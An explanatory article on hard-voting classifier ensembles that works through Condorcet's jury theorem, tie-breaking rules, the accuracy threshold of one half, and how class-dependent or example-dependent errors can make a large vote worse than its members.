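# Hard-voting ensembles of weak classifiers: when the vote beats its members, and the accuracy threshold near one half

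## Hard votes, weak classifiers and what "better" means

A classifier is a program that assigns each example it receives, such as a photograph, an email or a patient's record, to one class from a fixed list. The name of that class is the class label. A hard-voting ensemble is a group of classifiers, called its members. Each member votes for one label per example, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes.

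Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly, and the error rate is the remaining share. Member accuracy, written p, is the probability that a member labels a randomly drawn example correctly, so a member with p = 0.6 errs on four examples in ten. That member could have a 40% chance of error on every example, or it could always fail on the same 40% of them, and the two cases lead to very different results in a vote.

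A weak classifier does only somewhat better than chance. *Ensembles*, a page in the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of small decision trees, which choose a label through a few yes-or-no questions. How accurate a weak classifier is depends on the number of classes. With two equally common classes, a random guess is right half the time, so a weak classifier might have an accuracy of 0.55 or 0.6. With a hundred equally common classes, a random guess is right 1% of the time, so a classifier with an accuracy of 0.1 is ten times as accurate as chance even though it is wrong 90% of the time. Learning theory uses the term in a stricter sense, which matters for boosting, a method that trains ensemble members one after another.

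### One vote among five members

Suppose five members must label a photograph as cat, dog, fox or wolf. Each member scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. The numbers are invented.

| Member | Cat | Dog | Fox | Wolf | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | cat |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | cat |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | dog |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | fox |
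| 5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | wolf |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.15 | |

The hard vote uses only the last column. Cat has two votes and every other class has one, so cat wins by a plurality, which means more votes than any other class. It does not have a majority, which means more than half of all the votes, here at least three. If member 5 had also chosen cat, cat would have had a majority as well.

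A soft vote instead averages the members' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest average, which here is dog. Dog got the highest score from only one member, but it got the second-highest from the other four, and a hard vote discards that information.

Whether the extra information helps depends on the scores. The scikit-learn page *VotingClassifier* recommends soft voting for well-calibrated members. A member is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the labels it scores at 0.8 are correct. If member 3 gives every label it predicts a score of 0.85, right or wrong, its confidence distorts the average. Hard voting avoids this problem because it counts low-confidence and high-confidence votes equally.

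Writers in this field use "majority voting" loosely. The scikit-learn guide uses the term for plurality voting, which returns the most common label. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes majority voting as choosing the class with the most votes, but its formula requires more than half of them and otherwise gives no output. The first rule would label the photograph above "cat", while the second would give it no label. With two classes and an odd number of members, the two rules give the same result because one class must have more than half of the votes. This is one reason the theory usually starts with that case.

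### Ties

A tie occurs when two or more classes share the highest count. Suppose member 5 had chosen dog, so that cat and dog have two votes each and fox has one, and suppose the animal is in fact a dog. The ensemble's result on this photograph now depends on a convention:

- Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, break ties at random and credit the vote with its chance of being right. Two classes tie here, so the vote earns half a correct answer. A three-way tie that included the right class would earn a third.
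- The scikit-learn library takes the label that comes first in sort order. That is "cat", and the answer is wrong.
- Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, have five language models vote and treat a tie for first place as an abstention.
- *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (2026) gives the deciding voice to one named member, a small neural network. If member 3 had that role here, the answer would be "dog".

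These rules are all acceptable, but they have side effects. With two classes and an even number of members, breaking ties by sort order assigns every tied example to the same class. An abstention makes the vote hard to compare with a single classifier that always answers. Tieman and Markou count an unanswered question as not correct. Because a majority rule leaves many more questions unanswered than a plurality rule, they regard plurality as the fairer comparison with one member.

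Random tie-breaking is the most convenient rule for theory. Under this rule, a two-member vote is correct when both members are right, correct half the time when only one is right, and wrong when neither is. Its accuracy is therefore exactly the average of the two members' accuracies, however their errors are related and however many classes there are, so an ensemble needs at least three members to beat its members' average.

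Sarpe and colleagues show that, with two classes, one more correct vote raises the ensemble's score on an example only if it turns a one-vote loss into a tie or a tie into a win. An extra member changes nothing on an example that the other members already get right or wrong by a wide margin.

### Better than what?

Anyone who reports that an ensemble "improves accuracy" has a comparison in mind, and there are several to choose from.

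The mildest comparison is with the average member, whose accuracy is the mean of the members' accuracies. Picking one member at random gives the same expected accuracy, so a vote that beats this mean is better on average than a random pick.

Beating the best member is a harder test. If we already know which classifier is the most accurate, the alternative to voting is to use it alone, without running the others. Identifying it takes labelled examples, which should be different from the ones used to compare it with the vote. Suppose five members all guess at random on a hundred two-class questions. The luckiest will typically get about 56 right, so a vote that gets 50 will seem worse than the best member, even though all five are equally accurate on average. Tieman and Markou avoid this by choosing the best member on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half.

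Three invented accuracies are enough to separate the two tests. Let three members with independent errors have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on a two-class task. Their vote is right in these cases:

- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- the strong member and exactly one weak member are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432
- both weak members are right and the strong one is wrong: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

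The total is 0.792. The average member scores 0.7, so the vote passes the first test, but it fails the second by more than ten points. The two weak members correct the strong one on 3.6% of the examples and wrongly outvote it on 14.4%. If the strongest member had scored 0.65 instead, the vote would have reached 0.672 and passed both tests. Whether the vote beats its best member depends here on how far that member stands above the others.

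Hard votes have no general guarantee of passing even the first test, although one result about averaged scores can look like one. Wu and Ding (2021), in *A Dataset-Level Geometric Framework for Ensemble Classifiers*, treat all of a member's scores on a set of examples as one point and the correct answers as another. They prove that the average of the members' points is no farther from the correct answers than the members are on average. In their worked example, three members lie at distances of 0.83, 1.11 and 1.26, with a mean of 1.06. The averaged scores lie at 1.04, which is slightly better than the average member but clearly worse than the best.

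Wu and Ding call this averaging "majority voting", which is easy to misread because their theorem concerns distances, not the share of correct labels. A hard vote can be less accurate than every one of its members. Suppose that in a two-class task, three members are each right on a separate third of the examples. Each member's accuracy is one third, but on every example two of the three are wrong, so the vote's accuracy is zero.

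The last baseline is the constant guess, which assigns every example to the most common class. If 80% of the messages in a mailbox are genuine, a filter that lets everything through is 80% accurate. A member with 70% accuracy would do worse than this filter, even though its accuracy is well above one half.

In the study of sinus surgery, six members vote on each patient's outcome, and the vote is right for 85.7% of the test patients. It correctly classifies 96.5% of the patients in the larger class and 40% of those in the smaller one. These figures imply that about 81% of the patients belonged to the larger class, so always guessing that class would have scored within five points of the ensemble. The neural network on its own scored 85%. The reported figures fit a test set of 105 patients, in which case the vote was right for one more patient than the network. The researchers kept the network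 as their main model because they cared most about finding patients in the smaller class.

### Why people vote at all

A hard vote needs no training beyond that of its members. Stacking, a common alternative, trains another model to combine the members' outputs. The scikit-learn guide describes stacking as about as accurate as the best member, and sometimes more accurate, but computationally intensive. A hard vote also doesn't need the members' scores, so they can be entirely different kinds of classifier, including commercial services that return only an answer.

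The vote also gives some protection against choosing a bad classifier. Someone who picks blindly among the three members above has one chance in three of getting the 0.9 classifier and otherwise gets a 0.6, while the vote always gives 0.792. This protection is very useful when there are too few labelled examples to rank the candidates, and much less so when there are plenty. The guide recommends voting among models that perform about equally well, where there is no outstanding member for weaker ones to outvote.

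### The short answer

One half is the exact threshold when an odd number of members, at least three, vote between two classes, make errors independently, and all have the same accuracy p, strictly between 0 and 1. The vote is more accurate than a single member if p is above one half, less accurate if p is below it, and equally accurate if p is exactly one half. This is the core of Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Because all members are equally accurate, comparing the vote with the average member is the same as comparing it with the best one. When these assumptions don't hold, members above one half may produce a vote that is no improvement, and members below one half may still produce a good vote.

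The assumptions are these:

1. Every example is equally hard, so that a member with p = 0.6 has a 60% chance on each one. In practice some examples defeat most members, and an average above one half can hide them.
2. All members are equally accurate. Once they differ, a vote can beat the average member and lose to the best.
3. There are only two classes. With more, the wrong votes can scatter over several labels, and the right label can win with less than half of the votes.
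4. The members' errors are independent. This means that, for someone who knows the true class, learning whether one member is right gives no clue about whether another is. Classifiers that share training data tend to share mistakes as well, and a member that merely duplicates another adds a vote without adding information.

A plain vote also gives every member the same weight, regardless of its accuracy, and can combine members produced in any way. Boosting, by contrast, trains each new member to concentrate on the examples that earlier members got wrong, and gives the members unequal votes.

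## Why one half is the threshold for equal, independent members

Condorcet published his theorem in 1785, in an essay on how far to trust decisions that juries and assemblies reach by vote. Swetz and Barnett (Mathematical Association of America) call the essay a pioneering application of probability to social questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem was largely forgotten after his death, until Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958. Others found the result independently. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, mentions Edward Moore and Claude Shannon, who in 1956 showed how to build reliable circuits from less reliable relays. The proof uses only how often the voters are right, so they can be jurors, relays or classifiers.

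The theorem assumes two classes, an odd number n of members, the same accuracy p for every member on every example, and independent errors. Owen, Grofman and Feld also list the assumption that the two classes are equally likely before anyone votes. This does not affect the accuracy of the vote, since a member with the same accuracy on every example is right equally often in both classes, but it does affect whether a majority vote is the best way to combine the labels. Guillermo Owen, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*, adds that Condorcet implicitly assumed a juror is as likely to convict an innocent person as to free a guilty one. Equal accuracy on every example already implies this. A spam filter that catches 90% of spam but lets through only half of the genuine mail violates that premise.

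Under these premises the vote is right whenever at least (n + 1)/2 members are right, and its accuracy follows from the binomial formula:

accuracy of the vote = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of members that are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The probability that a particular k members are right and the rest are wrong is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This product requires independent errors, and it is the same for every set of k members because all members are equally accurate. The lower limit of the sum is correct only for two classes, where all the wrong members vote for the same label, so the right label wins exactly when more than half of the members are right.

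### Three members

With three members, the vote is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.6 this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, a gain of 4.8 points over a single member. In general the gain is

3p² − 2p³ − p = p(2p − 1)(1 − p)

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the factors p and 1 − p are positive, so the gain has the same sign as 2p − 1. The gain is therefore positive when p is above one half, negative when p is below it, and zero when p equals one half.

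Comparing the vote with one member, say member 1, gives the same result. The two differ only when members 2 and 3 both disagree with member 1. If member 1 is wrong and the others are right, which has probability (1 − p)p², the vote corrects a mistake. If member 1 is right and the others are wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)², the vote introduces one. At p = 0.6 the vote corrects a mistake on 14.4% of the examples and introduces one on 9.6%. At p = 0.5 both figures are 12.5%, so the vote is no more accurate than member 1.

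The gain shrinks smoothly to zero as p approaches one half. A vote of three members gains about 2.5 points at p = 0.55 and half a point at p = 0.51. The gain also shrinks towards p = 1, where members make few mistakes for the vote to correct. For three members, the largest gain is about 9.6 points, at a member accuracy of about 0.79.

*Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues) tabulates the binomial formula for member accuracies from 0.6 to 0.9. The first two rows below extend that table towards the threshold of one half, using the same formula.

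| Member accuracy | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.5150 | 0.5187 | 0.5219 | 0.5246 |
| 0.55 | 0.5748 | 0.5931 | 0.6083 | 0.6214 |
| 0.6 | 0.6480 | 0.6826 | 0.7102 | 0.7334 |
| 0.7 | 0.7840 | 0.8369 | 0.8740 | 0.9012 |
| 0.8 | 0.8960 | 0.9421 | 0.9667 | 0.9804 |
| 0.9 | 0.9720 | 0.9914 | 0.9973 | 0.9991 |

A majority vote of nine members, each with an accuracy of 0.9, makes fewer than one hundredth as many errors as a single member. With nine members at 0.6, the vote still makes about two thirds as many errors as one member. In small ensembles, improving the members helps more than adding new ones. For example, three members at 0.7 outperform nine at 0.6. These figures hold only for independent errors, and Kuncheva and colleagues compiled them as a baseline for studying classifiers whose errors are related.

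### Adding members two at a time

The table suggests that the vote keeps improving as the ensemble grows, as long as p is above one half. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, 2020) and Grossi both prove this by adding two members at a time, which keeps the number of members odd.

Adding two members to the ensemble changes its result in only two cases. If the old majority was wrong by one vote and both new members are right, the result becomes correct. If the old majority was right by one vote and both new members are wrong, the result becomes wrong.

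Suppose two members are added to an ensemble of three, all with p = 0.6. The original three lose by one vote on 28.8% of the examples, and both new members are right with probability 0.36, so the vote changes from wrong to right on 10.4% of all examples. The original three win by one vote on 43.2% of the examples, and both new members are wrong with probability 0.16, so the vote changes from right to wrong on 6.9% of all examples. The net gain of about 3.5 points raises the accuracy from 0.648 to 0.683, as in the table.

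For the general case, write m for the smallest majority, (n + 1)/2. A one-vote win has probability C(n, m)pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹, and a one-vote loss has probability C(n, m)pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵐ. Multiplying the loss by p² and the win by (1 − p)², then subtracting, gives

change in accuracy = (2p − 1) × C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ

Everything after the first factor is positive, so the sign again depends only on 2p − 1. When p is above one half, one-vote wins are more common than one-vote losses, so the two new members have more chances to spoil a correct result than to fix a wrong one. But they are also more likely to be both right than both wrong, and the ratio of those two probabilities is the square of the ratio of one-vote wins to one-vote losses. At p = 0.6, one-vote wins are 1.5 times as common as one-vote losses, and the new pair is 2.25 times as likely to be both right as both wrong, so it fixes 1.5 times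 as many results as it spoils.

The changes get smaller as the ensemble grows, but Shteingart and colleagues show that for p above one half they add up to exactly 1 − p, a single member's error rate, so the vote's accuracy tends to 1. The law of large numbers gives the same limit with less algebra. As n grows, the share of members that are right approaches p. If p is 0.6, that share is almost certain to be near 60% in a large ensemble, so a majority is almost certain to be right. If p is 0.4, the share approaches 40% and the vote's accuracy tends to 0. At exactly one half, every change is zero, so the vote's accuracy is one half at every odd size.

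The premises imply that accuracy approaches 100% as the ensemble grows, which is a good reason to doubt that real ensembles satisfy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it untenable that huge groups are infallible, since real voters share evidence that can mislead all of them at once.

Even under ideal conditions, adding members makes an ensemble more accurate but not more unanimous. With p = 0.6, about four members in ten dissent, whatever the ensemble's size. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers with an accuracy of 0.9 produce a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers vote on each side about 61% of the time. Treating any such split as a failure of the panel would therefore lead someone to distrust it far too often.

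### How many members a weak classifier needs

For a weak classifier the practical question is how fast the vote improves. A normal approximation, which replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve, gives a good estimate. The number of right votes has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)), and the vote is right when that number exceeds n/2. For 95% accuracy, the mean must lie about 1.645 standard deviations above n/2. Solving for n gives

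n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)²

When each member's accuracy p is near one half, p(1 − p) is close to one quarter, so the number of members needed to reach a given ensemble accuracy depends almost entirely on how far p is from one half. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number needed.

The proofs of the theorem also give guaranteed upper limits on the vote's error rate. Shteingart and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, to show that the error rate is below 4p(1 − p)/[n(2p − 1)²]. Sasahara and colleagues use a sharper bound, [4p(1 − p)] raised to the power n/2, which falls exponentially with n. The table gives approximate ensemble sizes for 95% accuracy under each method.

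| Member accuracy | Normal approximation | Exponential bound | Chebyshev bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 65 | 150 | 480 |
| 0.55 | 270 | 600 | 2,000 |
| 0.51 | 6,800 | 15,000 | 50,000 |

The normal approximation is better for planning because the two bounds, though safe, overestimate the number of members needed. Even so, 6,800 members is a lot. Training that many classifiers may be feasible, but making their errors independent is much harder, and the calculation is invalid without independence.

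An ensemble of 101 members has an accuracy of about 0.98 if each member's accuracy is 0.6, about 0.84 if it is 0.55, and only about 0.58 if it is 0.51. Any edge over one half is enough in principle, but a very small edge improves accuracy very little at the sizes people usually build.

The threshold also becomes sharper as the ensemble grows. The vote's greatest gain over a single member comes near p = 0.79 with three members and near p = 0.72 with nine, where it is about 20 percentage points. With more members the peak moves closer to one half, and in the limit the vote's accuracy jumps from 0 just below the threshold to 1 just above it.

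### Even-sized groups

The theorem assumes an odd number of members so that ties cannot occur. With random tie-breaking, an even group is exactly as accurate as a group with one fewer member, so adding a fourth member to a group of three does not change its accuracy.

With four members, a majority is correct with probability p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p). The vote ties with probability 6p²(1 − p)², and half of the ties are broken correctly. *Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying* (2017) shows that the total probability of a correct vote is 3p² − 2p³, the same as for three members.

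Adding a fourth member to a three-member ensemble does not change its accuracy if a fair coin toss breaks ties. The fourth vote matters only when the first three split two to one. If the majority was right and the fourth member is wrong, the vote is tied and the chance of a correct answer falls from 1 to one half. If the majority was wrong and the fourth member is right, the chance rises from 0 to one half. When each member's accuracy p is 0.6, the first case has probability 0.432 × 0.4 and the second 0.288 × 0.6. Both products are 0.1728, so the loss and gain cancel. The same cancellation occurs at every odd size and for every p, which is why results for odd groups, such as those in *More, better or different?* (2024), carry over to even groups with a fair coin toss.

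Other tie rules can change the accuracy, either overall or within each class. If a tie counts as a failure, four members with p = 0.6 are right only 47.5% of the time, which is worse than one member alone or random guessing. The scikit-learn rule breaks ties by choosing the label that comes first in sort order. If the two classes are equally common, this gives an overall accuracy of 64.8%, the same as breaking ties with a coin toss, but the four members are right on 82.1% of examples in the first class and 47.5% in the second.

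### Below one half

Sasahara and colleagues point out that the vote's accuracy at 1 − p is one minus its accuracy at p, so the gains above one half become equal losses below it. A vote of three members with an accuracy of 0.4 is right 35.2% of the time, and a vote of nine is right 26.7% of the time. Below one half, a single member is more accurate than any larger odd-sized group of equally accurate members. The 6,800 members that reach 95% at p = 0.51 would reach 5% at p = 0.49.

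If there are only two classes and the members are each less than 50% accurate, returning the label that lost makes the vote better than its members. Reversing the vote of nine members with accuracy 0.4 gives an accuracy of 73.3%, the same as nine members with accuracy 0.6. A classifier that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is right equally often. Reversing the vote works only with two classes, because with more, knowing that "cat" is wrong doesn't reveal which other label is right.

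The votes alone cannot show which side of one half the members' accuracy is on. As Sasahara and colleagues note, members with accuracy p and members with accuracy 1 − p produce the same distribution of splits. Nine members at 0.4 split seven to two, or agree unanimously, as often as nine members at 0.6. Distinguishing the two ensembles requires labelled examples, and many are needed when accuracy is near one half. A single member with an accuracy of 0.49 needs about 10,000 labelled examples before its expected score falls two standard errors below one half.

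Sasahara and colleagues describe a setting in which the equal-accuracy and independence premises hold exactly. Someone asks one language model the same yes-or-no question many times, with the same wording and settings, and takes the majority answer. If each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution, every answer has the same probability p of being right. But p varies from question to question. A model that is right on most questions may have p = 0.3 on a particular one, and asking it that question more times then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

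### When the equal vote is the best possible rule

The theorem compares the vote only with a single member. Under slightly stronger premises, Shteingart and colleagues prove that majority voting also has the lowest error rate of any rule for combining the same labels. They assume that the two classes are equally common, the members are equally accurate with p above one half, and the members' errors are independent.

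Suppose that a members label a message "spam" and b members label it "genuine". If it is spam, a members are right and b are wrong, so these votes have probability pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. If it is genuine, they have probability pᵇ(1 − p)ᵃ. The first probability divided by the second is

[p/(1 − p)]ᵃ⁻ᵇ

When p is above one half, p/(1 − p) is greater than 1, so the whole expression exceeds 1 exactly when a is greater than b. If the classes are equally common, the label with more votes is therefore the more probable one. No rule can beat always choosing the more probable class, even one that considers which member cast each vote.

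This expression depends only on the difference between a and b, so if the premises hold, a vote of 101 to 99 is exactly as reliable as one of 2 to 0. A one-vote win is no more reliable than a single member's label. In Grossi's example, each of three voters is right with probability two thirds, and so is a two-to-one majority. The vote's overall accuracy is an average over narrow and wide margins. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 14 advisers with an accuracy of 0.7 are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six.

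If any of the three conditions fails, another rule may do better. If members differ in accuracy, their votes need different weights, and if their errors are correlated, the vote may count the same evidence several times.

When one class is more common than the other, a majority vote can beat every member and still be less accurate than always guessing the common class. In the earlier mailbox example, 80% of the messages are genuine, so always guessing "genuine" is right 80% of the time. If three independent members each label every message correctly with probability 0.6, their majority vote is right only 64.8% of the time, as the theorem predicts. No rule based on these three labels can do better than always guessing "genuine". Each vote for spam multiplies the odds of spam by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so even a unanimous vote multiplies them by only 3.375, which is not enough to overcome starting odds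 of four to one against.

With nine members the votes become useful, and the most accurate rule labels a message "spam" only if at least seven members do. This rule is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the majority vote. But it catches only 23% of the spam, whereas the majority vote catches 73%, so someone who cares mainly about catching spam might still prefer the majority vote. Owen describes the same kind of remedy for members whose two types of mistake differ in probability, choosing one side only if it leads by a large enough margin.

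May's theorem, published in 1952 and proved in Grossi's notes, gives a different argument for majority voting that doesn't depend on the members' accuracies. With an odd number of voters and two options, majority voting is the only rule that always picks a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never drops a winning option because it has gained a vote. This is a good reason to count members equally when nothing distinguishes them. The argument is about fairness rather than accuracy, so it applies equally to members with an accuracy of 0.4, for which the majority label is the less probable one.

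## Why an average accuracy above one half is not enough

Condorcet's theorem assumes that each member has the same chance of being right on every example. Real classifiers are usually more accurate on one class than the other, or on some examples than the rest, and p averages over these differences. As a result, a large vote can be right only 50% of the time when its members are right 70% of the time, or right 75% of the time when its members are right 45% of the time.

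Both results come down to the dissenting votes. With two classes and an odd number of members, taking a vote amounts to replacing every member's label with the majority's label. This changes only the labels of the members that disagreed with the majority. A dissenter that was wrong now has the right label, and a dissenter that was right now has the wrong one. The vote therefore beats the average member exactly when dissenting votes are wrong more often than they are right, and its gain in accuracy is

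(wrong dissenting votes − right dissenting votes) / all votes

This holds regardless of how the members' errors are related. Under Condorcet's premises, with p above one half, votes against the majority are wrong more often than right at every ensemble size. When accuracy varies from example to example, this is no longer guaranteed.

### Members that are weaker on one class

One of the two classes, for instance "spam", is the positive class, and the other is the negative class. A member's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive examples that it labels positive. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative examples that it labels positive. If the classes are equally common, the member's accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2.

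Suppose half of all mail is spam, and each member of a spam filter checks for one warning sign, such as a suspicious link or a misspelt bank name. Each sign appears in 45% of spam and 5% of genuine mail, independently of the other signs. Every member then has a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.05, so its accuracy is (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 70%.

The formula for a vote of three, 3x² − 2x³, now applies to each rate separately. At least two of three members flag a spam message with probability 0.425 and a genuine one with probability 0.007. The vote catches less spam than a single member does, but it nearly eliminates false alarms. The reduction in false alarms slightly outweighs the additional missed spam, so the vote's accuracy is 70.9%, a little better than one member's.

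A vote of seven members is 69.6% accurate, already less accurate than a single member. In a very large ensemble, close to 45% of the members flag each spam message and close to 5% flag each genuine one. Neither share reaches one half, so the vote labels every message genuine and is right 50% of the time. On spam, the 45% who disagree with the majority are right, while on genuine mail the 5% who disagree are wrong. Averaged over both classes, correct dissenting votes make up 22.5% of all votes and incorrect ones 2.5%, so the majority vote is 20 points less accurate than the average member.

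*When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (Zhu, 2018) derives how a very large vote behaves for every combination of the two rates. When the classes are equally common, the vote's accuracy is as follows.

| | Average FPR below ½ | Average FPR above ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Average TPR above ½ | 100% | 50% (labels everything positive) |
| Average TPR below ½ | 50% (labels everything negative) | 0% |

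If one of the rates is exactly one half, the vote is right half the time on that class. Zhu calls the jumps between the cells phase transitions, the physics term for sudden changes such as freezing.

With equally common classes, the average member is better than a guess whenever the average TPR is higher than the average FPR. Zhu argues that a large vote needs more than this. If members are better than chance, the vote improves on them only if the average TPR is at least one half and the average FPR is at most one half. When both rates are on the same side of one half, a large vote always gives the same answer, so it is right half the time. Its accuracy is then below the average member's by half the difference between the two rates, and at least as far below the best member's. Voting helps in this case only if the members are worse than chance.

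The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Condorcet's jury theorem with a matching requirement. Each judge must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. A judge who convicts 45% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent is more likely right than wrong overall, but not when the defendant is guilty.

Zhu's jumps occur at one half whatever the class proportions, but those proportions determine whether the loss shows up in overall accuracy. Suppose that only one message in ten is spam. The same members, which correctly label 45% of spam and 95% of genuine messages, are now 90% accurate (0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.95). A very large ensemble of them labels every message genuine, so it is also 90% accurate, although it finds no spam. If spam is rarer still, the ensemble is more accurate than its members despite missing all the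 spam.

The theorem assumes that correlation between the members' votes within each class is limited, so that the variance of the number of positive votes grows no faster than the number of members. Independent members meet this condition, and so do members that are each strongly correlated with a few others and hardly at all with the rest. Zhu models the second case by arranging the members in a row and letting the correlation between two members shrink by a constant factor with each step between them. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, the limits in the table stay the same but the vote approaches them more slowly. With 100 members, the largest gain over the average member drops from about 40 points to a little over 20.

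The condition fails if every pair of members has the same positive correlation, however small, because the variance then grows with the square of the ensemble's size. Zhu considers this case more realistic for members produced by one random training procedure. A rough calculation, which Zhu calls speculative, suggests the requirement on the two rates is then stricter. At a correlation of 0.7, a TPR above one half and an FPR below it no longer guarantee any improvement, and the largest possible gain is a little over four points.

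### Moving the cut-off

The large spam ensemble fails because it requires half of the votes to label a message spam. A message that 45% of the members flag is almost certainly spam, and one that 5% flag is almost certainly genuine. In a very large ensemble, any cut-off between 5% and 45% therefore separates the two classes perfectly. The table shows the results when a quarter of the votes is enough to label a message spam.

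| Members | Accuracy of majority vote | Votes that make up a quarter | Accuracy with a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 1 | 84.6% |
| 5 | 70.3% | 2 | 86.1% |
| 9 | 68.9% | 3 | 92.1% |
| 101 | 57.8% | 26 | over 99.9% |

The rule is still a hard vote. It only stops treating the two labels alike.

A cut-off of a quarter is convenient, but the most accurate one is about a fifth of the votes. A vote for "spam" multiplies the odds of spam by 0.45/0.05 = 9, while a vote for "genuine" divides them by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73, so four votes for "genuine" almost exactly cancel one for "spam". With nine members, two votes for "spam" are then enough, which raises the accuracy from 92.1% to 94.5%. If the members were equally accurate on both classes, a vote for either label would shift the odds by the same factor, and the best cut-off would be one half, as in the proof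 by Shteingart and colleagues. Finding the best cut-off for other members requires labelled examples of both classes, to measure how often the members vote "spam" on each.

The cut-off also determines which kind of mistake the ensemble makes. The strictest rule is unanimity, where every member must vote positive, and the loosest accepts a single positive vote. If two members make independent errors, the ensemble's false positive rate is the product of theirs when both must vote positive, and its false negative rate is the product of theirs when one positive vote is enough.

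*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports this trade-off for a system that identifies which speakers at city council meetings are members of the public. The system combines classifiers built on one language model that processes audio. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision (the share of speakers labelled "public" who really were), at 93.0%. Accepting a "public" label from either of two gave the highest recall (the true positive rate), at 85.4%. A majority vote of three had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Its accuracy was 87.7%, one percentage point above the best of its three members, which scored 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% alone.

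Majority and unanimous voting can give very different results when the positive class is rare, as this HIV testing example with invented figures illustrates. A test detects 99% of infections and gives a false alarm for 2% of uninfected people. A clinic uses it three times on each of 100,000 people, 100 of whom are infected, and the errors are independent.

| Rule for a positive diagnosis | Infections found, of 100 | False alarms |
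|---|---|---|
| One test | 99 | 1,998 |
| At least two positive tests of three | 99.97 | 118 |
| Three positive tests of three | 97 | 0.8 |

The majority rule finds nearly every infection and cuts false alarms by a factor of 17, but it still makes more mistakes than telling everyone they are uninfected, which would be wrong 100 times. About 2.4% of people with exactly two positive tests are infected. Requiring every test to be positive leads to only about four mistakes, but three of them are missed infections.

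The majority rule misses about three fewer infections than the unanimity rule but gives about 117 more false alarms. It is the better rule only if missing an infection is at least 40 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true if a further test follows. The independence assumption makes both rules look better than they are, because something in a person's blood that causes an error in one test may cause the same error in all three.

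### When some examples are harder than others

Accuracy can also vary within a class. A photograph taken in fog is harder to classify than one taken in sunlight, and a member's overall accuracy does not show how many photographs of each kind there were.

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, analyse this using the wrong-vote share W, the fraction of members that label a given example wrongly. If two of five members mislabel a photograph, its W is 0.4. The members' average error rate and the vote's error rate can both be calculated from the distribution of W over the examples.

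- The average member's error rate is the mean of W. The mean error rate of the members and the mean wrong-vote share of the examples both equal the number of wrong votes divided by the number of all votes.
- The vote's error rate, with two classes and an odd number of members, is the share of examples on which W is above one half.

The members' average accuracy is a poor guide to how often their accuracy on an example exceeds one half, so ensembles with the same average can have very different vote accuracies. Suppose the members' errors are independent on each example, but their chance of being right depends on the example. In the first case, each member is right 90% of the time on half of the examples and 40% of the time on the rest, an average of 65%. In the second case, each member is right 55% of the time on three quarters of the examples and 15% of the time on the rest, an average of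 45%.

| Members | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 66.2% | 44.6% |
| 5 | 65.4% | 45.1% |
| 9 | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| 101 | 51.0% | 63.3% |
| Limit | 50% | 75% |

In a very large ensemble of the first kind, W is close to 0.1 on the easy half and close to 0.6 on the hard half, so the vote is right on every easy example and wrong on every hard one. Compared with the average member, the vote gains 10 points of accuracy on the easy half and loses 40 on the hard half, a net loss of 15 points over all examples.

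In the second case, W is close to 0.45 on three quarters of the examples and 0.85 on the rest. Members are barely better than a coin toss on the first group, but that is enough for a large vote to get all of those examples right. The vote gets the remaining quarter wrong, and since only about 15% of members are right there, it overrules few correct votes.

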